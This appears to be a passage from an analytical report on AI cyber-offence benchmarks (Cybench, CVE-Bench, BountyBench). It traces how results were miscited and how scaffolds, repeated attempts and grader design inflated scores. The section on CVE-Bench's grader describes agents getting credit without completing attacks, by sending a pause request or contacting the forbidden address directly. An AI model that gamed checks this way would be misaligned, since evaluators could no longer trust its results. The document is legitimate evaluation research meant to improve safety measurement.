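NTIA concluded that the extra cyber risk from open models was uncertain. It noted that attackers could already get free tools such as Metasploit, much as Rohlf had argued in his criticism of the Illinois group. The two citations illustrated a danger already on NTIA's list and do not seem to have affected how serious the agency thought it was.

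### How claims changed as they spread

Waters (2024) reported the 87% result in *Generative AI Agents Can Exploit Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, published in an education technology magazine on 1 July 2024, but gave the title of the February website paper, which describes a different experiment. He was otherwise fairly careful. He wrote that there were 15 flaws, that GPT-4 had received descriptions of them, and that its success rate fell to 7% without them, but he left out the five attempts.

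TechRepublic's article on the January 2025 report links to another TechRepublic story, with the headline that GPT-4 "Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities". The text beside the link doesn't mention that the test covered 15 flaws or that GPT-4 was given descriptions of them. The headline generalizes from this small sample to one-day vulnerabilities as a whole.

Academic surveys were no more reliable. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024) misreports the February agent's pass at 5 as a success rate of up to 73.3% "in hacking attempts". The agent succeeded in 42.7% of individual attempts.

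*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gets more of the detail wrong. Its summary of the April paper compares GPT-4's 87% with 0% for "commercial vulnerability scanners". The tools were ZAP and Metasploit, which Fang and colleagues ran as open-source software. The word "commercial" suggests that GPT-4 beat products that companies pay for. The summary also doesn't mention that GPT-4 was given CVE descriptions, although Fang and colleagues repeat in their conclusion that only GPT-4 "with the CVE description" could exploit the flaws.

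The same survey wrongly describes the flaws in the June test as unpublished and "previously unknown". Zhu and colleagues are partly to blame, because they put "Zero-Day" in the title and repeated the claim in their conclusion, so a reader who skipped their definition could easily make this mistake. They warned in their limitations section that they had tested only open-source web software, which might be a biased sample, but none of the later accounts described here includes that warning.

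The survey also claims that someone can start such an attack with a single instruction in plain language, but in the experiment, the researchers tailored the agents' prompts to each flaw.

The table shows which of four qualifications appear in the passages that cite the Illinois papers. A dash means the agents in that test received no description of the flaw.

| Document | Paper | Claim | Few tasks | Description supplied | Best of five | Isolated test sites |
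|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* | February | An agent can hack a highly insecure website | No | – | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | June, judging by the wording | Teams of agents can find unknown flaws | No | – | No | No |
| NTIA | April | Fine-tuned models could help attackers | No | No | No | No |
| NTIA | February | Some closed models can hack websites | No | – | No | No |
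| Waters | April, under February's title | GPT-4 can exploit 87% of one-day flaws | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* | February | Up to 73.3% of hacking attempts succeed | No | – | No | No |
| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | April | GPT-4 exploits 87% of flaws and commercial scanners 0% | No | No | No | No |
| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* | June | Teams of agents can exploit unknown flaws | No | – | No | No |

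None of these passages mentions the five attempts or the isolated test sites. The news article with the wrong title kept more of the qualifications than any official report or academic survey. The qualifications mattered less in the official reports, which gave no success rates and used cautious wording such as "highly insecure" and "initial evidence". This avoided exaggerating the numbers but did not prevent misunderstandings about what the researchers had tested.

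### Testimony that progress was on trend

By 2026, the industry was using academic results to argue that AI's hacking ability should have surprised no one. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 4 June, its executive director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the latest models continued a long trend (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He was responding to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had completed every Cybench task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had solved a difficult test network at the UK's AI Security Institute.

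Meserole did not cite the Illinois papers, PentestGPT or InterCode-CTF. He based his argument on a forecast and on newly discovered flaws. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. At the start of 2026, the leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos.

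The forecast was roughly right, but it was about programming, and the dispute was about hacking. It also supports Meserole's case less than he suggested. A rise from 80% to 93% within a few months cuts the share of unsolved tasks from 20% to 7%, so someone who believed that Mythos was a sudden jump could cite the same figures.

As evidence of AI hacking ability, Meserole listed discoveries of previously unknown flaws. In the summer of 2024, an AI system in the US government's competition found and patched one in SQLite. In late spring 2025, Berkeley researchers working on CyberGym used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find 15. Google announced about 20 from Big Sleep that summer. These were real zero-days, unlike the flaws in Zhu and colleagues' test, and they show that the ability existed well before Mythos.

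The teams searched different software with different amounts of effort, so their counts don't establish a rate of progress. Meserole also gave no comparable count for Mythos, so his list cannot show whether the model was on the trend or above it. His claim that policymakers could have seen the general direction from published research is better supported.

Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but in response to the trend he wanted policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI threats rather than build new institutions. The Forum runs one of those channels, and its members make the models in question. He also called for harder benchmarks, because many models now score so highly on the public ones that the results no longer show improvement.

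## Cybench, a shared set of hacking puzzles, from August 2024

Researchers at Stanford University released Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional security contests, in August 2024. Within three months the US government had tested an unreleased model on it, and by early 2025 Anthropic was publishing scores on it. Neither appears to have based a safety decision on those scores. By early 2026, Anthropic's best models solved every task the company gave them, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between strong models. Low scores had also been hard to interpret, because a model's result depended heavily on the agent software around it and the number of attempts.

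### How Stanford chose the tasks

In *Cybench*, Andy Zhang and 26 colleagues say they wanted recent tasks that required real hacking skills and ranged from easy to very hard. They took the tasks from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, whose organisers had published the puzzles with detailed solutions. The team's online summary gives the size of each contest.

| Contest | Organiser | Teams | Tasks in Cybench |
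|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | Company | 4,493 | 17 |
| SekaiCTF | CTF organisation | 981 | 12 |
| Glacier | CTF organisation | 831 | 9 |
| HKCert | Government | More than 500 | 2 |

The tasks cover cryptography, web attacks, reverse engineering, forensics and the exploitation of compiled programs, plus a miscellaneous category. Some involve flaws from the CVE catalogue. Earlier academic sets were easier. InterCode-CTF took its tasks from a school contest, and a set from New York University drew on a university contest.

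The Stanford team chose recent contests so that models would not have seen the solutions in training. New York University researchers had reported that, on their own set of puzzles, Claude 3 beat the median human score on those from the 2022 finals but scored nothing on those from 2023, which came after its training data ended. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks appeared after December 2023, the latest training cutoff of any model the Stanford team tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

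Each task also comes with a script that solves it, which the team runs automatically to confirm that the task still works. This guards against unsolvable puzzles like those users later found in InterCode-CTF, though the US government's testers had to fix bugs in some Cybench tasks.

### Subtasks and first solve times

When only the flag counts, an agent that does most of a CTF task and then gets stuck scores zero, the same as one that never understood it. To give partial credit, the Stanford team divided each task into subtasks, a series of questions ending with the flag.

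One task, for example, requires the agent to get past a website's one-time password. In its five subtasks, the agent must identify the file that exposes the login details, the file that contains the flaw in the password check, and two details of that flaw, and then find the flag. GPT-4o answered four of the five correctly, including the flag, but failed to identify the file that contained the flaw.

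*Cybench* reports three scores:

- Unguided performance is the share of tasks the agent solves without seeing the subtasks.
- Subtask-guided performance is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through the earlier questions.
- Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tasks.

The questions also give hints. The second one in the example reveals that the password check can be bypassed. A high subtask score therefore shows what a model can do with guidance from someone who knows the solution.

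Cybench measures a puzzle's difficulty by first solve time, which is how long it took the first human team to solve it in the contest. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. First solve time is more objective than the points used in earlier sets, which organisers assigned before anyone attempted the puzzles.

First solve time is still a rough measure. It reflects the fastest of hundreds or thousands of teams, so a typical professional would usually need longer. But the clock runs from the start of the contest, so the time may include work on other puzzles. The US government's testers also warned that team sizes differed between contests and that the times for one contest counted only its top eight teams. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* nevertheless uses first solve times as task lengths to study how long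 a task AI can complete. Cybench's times at least come from people, while the paper's times for the New York University set are estimates made with AI assistance.

### The first scores

The Stanford team tested eight models. Each had one attempt per task, with at most 15 steps, or five per subtask when the task was split into subtasks. The agent's memory held only its instructions and the last three exchanges.

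| Model | Tasks solved unguided | Tasks solved with subtasks | Subtasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

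The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks unguided and GPT-4o solved five. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so luck could easily account for the two-task difference. Luck may also explain why three of the models seemed to do slightly worse with guidance.

First solve time predicted the models' success well. The models solved most of the tasks that had taken humans up to 11 minutes and, without guidance, none that had taken longer. The Stanford team thought the harder puzzles needed insights that take experts time to reach. No model solved the hardest puzzle, even when the subtasks named the kind of attack to use.

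The team also tried four scaffolds with its two best models, this time counting the best of three attempts. Giving the agent fuller control of a terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. The same scaffold can help one model and lower another's score, so using it for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison.

### Why Stanford built it

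*Cybench* says that policymakers, model providers and researchers want to measure what hacking agents can do. It cites Executive Order 14110 as calling cybersecurity a key AI risk and urging more work on benchmarks. It also describes existing tests by OpenAI and the UK's AISI, which sorted CTF tasks into high-school, university and professional levels. Outsiders could not run these tests because neither organisation had published its test set.

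Governments and laboratories wanted tests like Cybench before it was released. OpenAI and AISI were already testing models for hacking, so Cybench did not prompt them to start, but it offered an open version of a kind of test they were running in private.

Open Philanthropy funded the work, as it had funded part of the Illinois group's research. The Stanford team also wanted to help penetration testers, and gave this as one reason for publishing everything. It sided with Happe and Cito, who had released their code, over the Illinois group, which had withheld its own. It argued that similar tools were already public, that other researchers must be able to check results, and that governments needed evidence before regulating. It admitted that publication might help others develop stronger agents faster. In the online summary, it also justified publication by saying that its tests "did not reveal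 significant risks", but this reason weakens as the agents improve.

### The government tests of late 2024

The first official use of Cybench was in a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the model before Anthropic released it in October 2024 and published the results in November. US AISI was the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

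Only the US institute ran Cybench. It gave each model ten attempts at every task, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The new Claude solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 35% for the best of three older models. The difference was one task, well within the margin of error.

The UK institute used 47 other tasks, 32 of them private. Claude solved 90% of the tasks suited to a technical person without security training and 36% of those suited to someone with one to three years in the field. It did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. The UK team thought this might be because models had seen some public solutions, but it had too few tasks to be sure.

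In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 45% of Cybench's tasks (18) within ten attempts, compared with 35% (14) for the best earlier model. The three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. On the UK institute's easier tasks, o1 scored 79%, below the upgraded Claude's 90%, so the combined results do not show that o1 was clearly the stronger hacker.

For the o1 test, security experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of the runs. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models could do in practice, neither of which automatic scoring measures.

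The institutes gave both companies their initial findings before release, so the companies may have considered the Cybench scores, but the reports contain no evidence that a release depended on them. Both reports state that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or suitable to release, and neither sets a Cybench score that would count as dangerous.

### What developers did with the scores

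In its early 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model solved 15 of 34 Cybench tasks at least once, compared with 14 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic included the tasks as a common benchmark for comparing models and did not consider them "load-bearing" for its threat model.

The tests that informed Anthropic's decision were mostly private challenges it had developed with outside experts. It wanted these to be harder than public puzzles and closer to real attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. Anthropic would have run a harder set if the model had succeeded broadly on the medium challenges, but the model fell short.

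A month later, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) used Cybench to show publicly how quickly the company's models were improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the tasks within five attempts, up from about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Anthropic also wrote that tests by the US and UK institutes had informed its choice of safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It did not specify which tests, so a Cybench result may have influenced that choice.

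Anthropic's percentages are hard to compare with other testers'. In both the US institute's second report and Anthropic's system card, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14 tasks, which is 35% of the institute's 40 tasks but 41% of the 34 that Anthropic ran. The 5% figure also looks low, because Anthropic's best model in March 2024 was presumably Claude 3 Opus, which solved 10% in Stanford's test with a single attempt.

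Other companies adopted Cybench too. The Frontier Model Forum's review of its members' safety policies lists the cyber benchmarks each company cites. Three companies, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta, cite Cybench, and no other hacking benchmark on the list has as many citing companies. OpenAI cites CVE-Bench instead, and Microsoft cites a different benchmark.

The Forum describes an emerging agreement that no single test should settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Cybench alone would be a poor basis for that decision. Amazon's threshold is about finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation, and one of Meta's is about breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. A model that fails easy CTF tasks probably cannot do either, but it may still be unable to do them even if it solves every task.

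### From 17.5% to 100%

Later scores come from notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One page of the notes, *Section 3*, describes the model as "saturating the benchmark", meaning it scores too high for the test to measure further improvement. Another page, *Cybench*, gives the number of trials behind each score.

| Model | Tester | Tasks | How the score counts attempts | Score | Role in a safety decision |
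|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Stanford | 40 | Single attempt | 17.5% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | US institute | 40 | At least one success in ten | 32.5% | Shared with Anthropic, no verdict on release |
| o1 | US institute | 40 | At least one success in ten | 45% | Shared with OpenAI, no verdict on release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 34 | At least one success | 44% | Reported for comparison |
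| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 35 | Average of 30 | 89% | None evident |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | Average of 30 | 96% | None evident |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 35 | Average of 30 | 100% | None evident |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 | Average of 10 | 100% | None evident |

The table understates the rise because the later scores are averages over single attempts, while for several earlier ones, one success in any attempt was enough. By the stricter single-attempt measure, o1 had scored 34.5%.

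Meserole told Congress that Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. However, Anthropic had run only 35 of the 40 tasks, because of limits in its infrastructure, and its chart shows the same perfect score for Opus 4.6. *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (AI World, 2026) says Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only over 30 attempts, while Mythos succeeded the first time, which could explain the discrepancy. AI World is not very reliable on this subject, since it names GPT-4o as the best model of 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the higher score. Rounding could also explain the discrepancy, because Opus 4.6 could have failed up to five of its 1,050 attempts and still had a score that rounds to 1.00.

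Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public but restricted Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. The two models had the same Cybench score, so Cybench results could not have justified treating them differently.

The perfect scores may also partly reflect memorization. Stanford tried to prevent this by choosing recent tasks, nearly half of which were newer than most of the tested models' training data. This stopped working as newer models trained on later data, which could include the public puzzles and solutions. In 2025, Anthropic had built new challenges to check whether Claude's progress on CTF tasks was real, and was confident that it was. That supports the general trend, but it doesn't show that the last few points gained on Cybench reflect real improvement.

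The Stanford team expected Cybench to stay relevant for years and designed it so that others could add tasks. The original tasks stayed relevant for about 20 months. Anthropic never relied on them much, so there was no clear point at which it stopped. By July 2025, Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) covered tests ranging from single CTF tasks to simulations of complex networks.

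UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI wanted more than puzzles, so it also ran the model on test networks.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Stanford and the US institute ran three of the same models, or versions of them, on the same 40 tasks within a few months of each other and got widely different results.

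| Model | Stanford: one attempt, 15 steps | US institute: average attempt, 100 messages | US institute: at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17.5% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |

The score of o1-preview rose from 10% to 35% without any change to the model. The increase came partly from a better agent and longer runs, and partly from counting the best of ten attempts. The US institute had also fixed some faulty tasks. When it cut the limit to 15 steps, every model's success rate dropped sharply.

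Stanford's finding that models could not solve any task with a first solve time above 11 minutes also depended on its agent. In the institute's first test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o each solved a 75-minute task at least once in ten attempts. A policymaker who read only the Stanford results would have considerably underestimated these models.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. The older InterCode-CTF puzzles are another example of how much it matters. In late 2024, Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a simple agent solved 95% of them. Google DeepMind had reported 29% earlier that year, and a more elaborate academic agent had reached 72%. Palisade used only ordinary tools, a prompt that had the model plan before acting, and several attempts. Part of the increase from 29% to 95% came from newer models rather than better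 elicitation.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a 2025 study led from Princeton, tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small compute budget. The researchers considered five methods: trying again, allowing longer runs, refining the prompt, refining the agent's workflow, and training the model on its own successes. With the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, they raised an agent's InterCode-CTF score by more than 40% relative to its starting point, so an agent that began at 50% would rise above 70%. They did this without help from a stronger model or a human expert. Hacking suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked and keep whatever succeeds.

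A small number of attempts adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails a task in all *n* independent attempts, its true chance of success per attempt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% for ten attempts and 95% for one, so Stanford's single attempts ruled out very little on any one task.

More effort does not always help, however. Doubling the limit from 50 messages to 100 raised the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by less than one percentage point. The UK institute also gave the same model the right strategy and partly written code for one task it had failed, but the model still could not produce a working exploit. Such checks make a low score more convincing because they show that the model had a fair chance.

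To use a low score as evidence of safety, an assessor would therefore need to show that the score had stopped rising as the budget grew, and to leave a margin for better agents that appear after release. The margin should be larger for open models, because they can't be withdrawn and anyone can retrain them. The US AISI and UK AISI report on Claude similarly warns that users would probably find ways to improve on its results. AISI has since allowed much longer runs, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its hardest CTF tasks, 20 times its limit on the easier ones.

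### Turning scores into estimates of harm

Even a well-measured score does not show how likely a damaging attack is or how much it would be likely to cost. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, tried to estimate these using expert judgement. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues ran a pilot study in which experts looked at information from Cybench and estimated probabilities in an attack scenario.

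A larger SaferAI study followed later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It contains nine models of different kinds of attack and works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers break an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.
2. They identify what determines the total harm: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success.
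3. Experts estimate how each of these would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, a newer benchmark based on real software. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts.
4. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which produces a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is 100 × 2 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. Experts then learn that a new model can solve Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to 75 minutes. They estimate that it would draw in 20 more groups and raise the success rate to 8%. The expected harm rises to 120 × 2 × 0.08 × $1 million, or $19.2 million a year.

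The multiplication is easy to check, and records of past attacks can help set the starting values. The weakest step is the experts' estimate of the new success rate from a puzzle score. Nobody has data on criminals who used models with known Cybench scores, so the experts have to guess how far skill at puzzles carries over to defended networks. If their estimates of that rate in the example ranged from 5% to 15%, the result would range from $12 million to $36 million.

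Problems with the score also affect the estimate. Experts who saw Stanford's 10% for o1-preview might estimate a much lower success rate than experts who saw the US institute's 35% for the same model. Now that the strongest models all score close to 100%, experts cannot use Cybench to rank them.

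## Tests built on real software flaws, 2025–2026

In 2025, three university groups released benchmarks made from flaws in real software, as an alternative to puzzle sets such as Cybench. Daniel Kang's group at Illinois, which had published the 2024 papers on GPT-4 agents, built CVE-Bench. The Cybench team at Stanford built BountyBench, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym. By November 2025, OpenAI was using CVE-Bench as one of three tests to judge whether a model might have reached the company's "High" cybersecurity level. This is the clearest evidence that Kang's group directly influenced a laboratory's tests, although OpenAI had tested models for hacking since GPT-4 and a US government institute had helped develop the benchmark. CVE-Bench's automatic grader had faults that inflated scores, and OpenAI may have used a version with these faults.

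### How CVE-Bench works

For their April 2024 test, Kang's group picked 15 flaws and judged by hand whether each attack worked. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) used 40 flaws, a stated selection rule and an automatic grader. They started with every CVE published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept only reproducible, platform-independent critical flaws in free, open-source web applications. This rule leaves less room for choosing convenient targets, but it still favours flaws that researchers can reproduce.

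"Critical" means a score of at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Flaws that are easier to exploit score higher on this scale, so a set of critical flaws may be easier for an agent than a random sample would be.

The agent receives the address of a website and eight possible goals, and it succeeds if it achieves any one of them. The goals are to take the site offline, read its files, create a file on the server, read the database, change the database, log in as the administrator, raise an ordinary user's privileges, or make the server contact a forbidden address. A grading program runs alongside the application and checks for each result, for example by testing whether the database has changed. The researchers also produced a working attack for every flaw to make sure the tasks were solvable. Each attack took 5 to 24 hours to produce.

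The eight goals let agents succeed in ways the researchers had not planned. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, did better without the description of the flaw, because it found easier flaws than the ones described. A CVE-Bench score therefore measures how often an agent can break into a site that has at least one critical flaw, not how often it finds that particular flaw.

### The first CVE-Bench scores

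Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds: AutoGPT, the agent from Cybench, and the team of specialist agents their group had introduced in June 2024. Each agent had 30 steps and five attempts per task. The best results were 13% of flaws (five of 40) without the description and 25% (ten of 40) with it. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best score with the description, but its results section and conclusion give 25%.

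These scores are far below the 87% that the group's GPT-4 agent reached in April 2024, also with descriptions and five attempts. The 95% interval for ten successes in 40 is about 14% to 40%, which does not overlap with the April result's 62% to 96%. The lower scores are not a failed replication, because the model, the scaffolds and the kinds of flaw all differed. They do suggest that the 87% depended a good deal on the particular 15 flaws and on the agent's access to the web, where exploits for most of them were public. The 87% was a poor guide to the general success rate against published flaws.

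The Cybench agent exploited only one flaw (2.5%) when given the description. Zhu and colleagues explain that its design suits puzzles with a clear target, whereas their tasks require exploration. The team of specialists did better partly because Zhu and colleagues had given it sqlmap, an existing program that automates attacks on databases. Database access made up 68% of the team's successes without the description and 30% with it. This supports Chris Rohlf's argument that ordinary security tools can already do much of this work. However, having the tool was not enough, since the Cybench agent also tried sqlmap on most targets.

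The whole benchmark cost less than $100 to run and needed no security experts to judge the results, so a laboratory could repeat it for each new model.

### Two faults in the grader

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) reported that CVE-Bench had been giving agents credit for failed attacks. Kang's group, which had developed CVE-Bench, led the audit. The 25 authors also included two members of the Cybench team, four staff of the UK's AISI and two from Amazon.

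"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" proposes two conditions for a sound benchmark. First, an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Second, the grader should record a success only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist and applies it to ten well-known benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven failed the first condition in some respect, seven failed the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how their developers reported results. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some requests were impossible and the correct response was to leave everything unchanged.

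In CVE-Bench, the checklist exposed a fault in how the grader recognised a type of database attack in which the attacker makes the database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for a request to pause but did not check that the database had paused. An agent could pass just by sending such a request, which attackers often do to find out whether a site is vulnerable. The fault inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 tasks.

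The other fault was in the goal of making the website's server contact a forbidden address. The agent was on the same network as that address, so it could contact the address directly without attacking the website. The researchers became suspicious because agents kept passing this part of the test. After they blocked the direct route, success rates fell by 10%.

The first overestimate is larger than the original paper's best score, 25%, so it must come from other runs, perhaps with a stronger agent. The March scores were therefore not necessarily zero, but the size of the error shows how much a score can depend on a single grading rule. Kang's group had replaced judging by hand, which outsiders could not check, with an automatic grader that was easier to check but still gave wrong scores.

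### OpenAI's use of CVE-Bench

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) explains why the company chose its three cyber tests. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and "consistency in operations", meaning working consistently enough to attack many targets or avoid discovery. It tested the first with professional CTF tasks, the second with its own test networks, and the third with CVE-Bench.

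OpenAI introduced its test networks in April 2025, revised its CTF tasks in July, and added CVE-Bench in November, eight months after Zhu and colleagues published it. OpenAI ran version 1.0 of the benchmark without giving the model a description of the flaw or the website's source code. It used only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the others to its own systems.

Its single-attempt scoring was also stricter than the Illinois group's, which counted a flaw as exploited if one of five attempts worked. OpenAI's experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward, so how often a model failed mattered more than whether it could ever exploit them. A model with an 87% chance of success against each target would break into ten in a row about 25% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would do so about 35% of the time.

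OpenAI now defines a "High" model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Such a model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI treats excellent results on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for this rating.

| Model | CVE-Bench score | OpenAI's judgement |
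|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Slightly below 87% | Not consistent enough for High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87% | Not consistent enough for High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | Passed the thresholds on all three tests, so treated as High |

The first score in the table is approximate because VentureBeat reported only that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came a close second to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance strong but wrote that even occasional mistakes were incompatible with large-scale attacks. The model also missed the threshold for CTF tasks. In December 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.

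GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards for a High model, including monitoring for dangerous use and identity checks for people who often use the riskier abilities.

OpenAI did not publish its CVE-Bench threshold. If it judged GPT-5.2-Codex's consistency by this score, the threshold must be above 87% and no higher than 90%. With three runs on each of 34 tasks, the gap between the two models is about three runs out of 102. Even if every run were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

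The stronger evidence for a real improvement comes from the test networks, where the share of scenarios passed rose from 53% to 80%. The CTF results did not improve. OpenAI called the two CVE-Bench scores comparable, although it took the slightly lower error rate as a possible sign of High capability.

### Whether the grading faults affected OpenAI's scores

Version 1.0 appears to be the original release, and OpenAI was still using it seven months after the audit. The system cards do not mention repairs to the grader, so the fault in grading database attacks could have raised OpenAI's scores. The shortcut to the forbidden address depended on how the machines were connected, so moving the tasks to OpenAI's own systems may have removed it.

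Inflated scores would have made OpenAI more cautious, since a high score counts towards a stricter rating. If the first two models' true scores were lower, the decisions not to rate them as High would be even easier to defend. But inflation would weaken the finding that GPT-5.3-Codex worked consistently.

The six missing tasks matter less, because failing all of them would have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 90% to about 77%, still far above the 13% that GPT-4o reached with five attempts.

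A more recent academic score is much lower than OpenAI's. *CyberEvolver* (May 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold after each failure. Using Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model, and allowed to try 16 versions of itself, the agent exploited 15 of 40 flaws (37.5%) without being given descriptions of them. The highest earlier score the researchers list is 25%, but their list omits OpenAI's results. OpenAI's score may be higher because its models are much stronger, its scaffold was better, or the grading differed. Running GPT-5.3-Codex with the repaired grader would show how much the grading differences matter.

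### Did the Illinois group shape OpenAI's tests?

OpenAI cited the paper from Kang's group at Illinois, ran the group's tasks and gave the score a defined role in a safety decision. Anthropic, by contrast, reported Cybench scores only for comparison. OpenAI also said a lack of consistency was the reason it did not rate GPT-5.2-Codex as High, so the Illinois group's test probably helped determine when OpenAI turned on its strictest cyber safeguards.

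The evidence that the group set OpenAI's agenda is much weaker. OpenAI had listed cybersecurity as a catastrophic risk in 2023, before the group's first hacking paper, and already had two other cyber tests when it added CVE-Bench. OpenAI says it derived the need for consistency from past attacks, and it could have measured consistency by repeating its own tasks and scoring single attempts. With CVE-Bench, it did not have to build its own test from real flaws, and outsiders could run the same test.

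Government and industry testing of language-model agents also influenced the research. Zhu and colleagues justified CVE-Bench partly by pointing to the growth of this testing, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o system card and an agreement between the US and UK governments on AI safety. They designed the benchmark for testing that was already under way, and they thanked the US AI Safety Institute, a prospective user, for contributing to its development.

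The group had shared its 2024 findings with OpenAI, so the company probably knew of the group's work through personal contact as well as its papers. The published record does not show who proposed CVE-Bench for the 2025 tests.

### BountyBench: attack and defence on the same software

CVE-Bench measures only attacks, while *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared attack with defence by testing whether agents could find, exploit and repair the same flaws. It used 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems whose maintainers or sponsors had paid bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. The bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485 and give a rough idea of what each flaw was worth to defenders.

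Each flaw gives rise to three tasks:

- In Detect, the agent receives the software and must find a flaw and write a working attack, without being told what is wrong.
- In Exploit, it receives a report on a particular flaw and must write an attack that achieves a set result.
- In Patch, it receives details of the flaw and must change the code so that the attack no longer works and the software still does.

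In one of the systems, a customer could delete another customer's project because the software did not check who owned it. An agent passes Exploit by deleting the project and Patch by adding the missing check.

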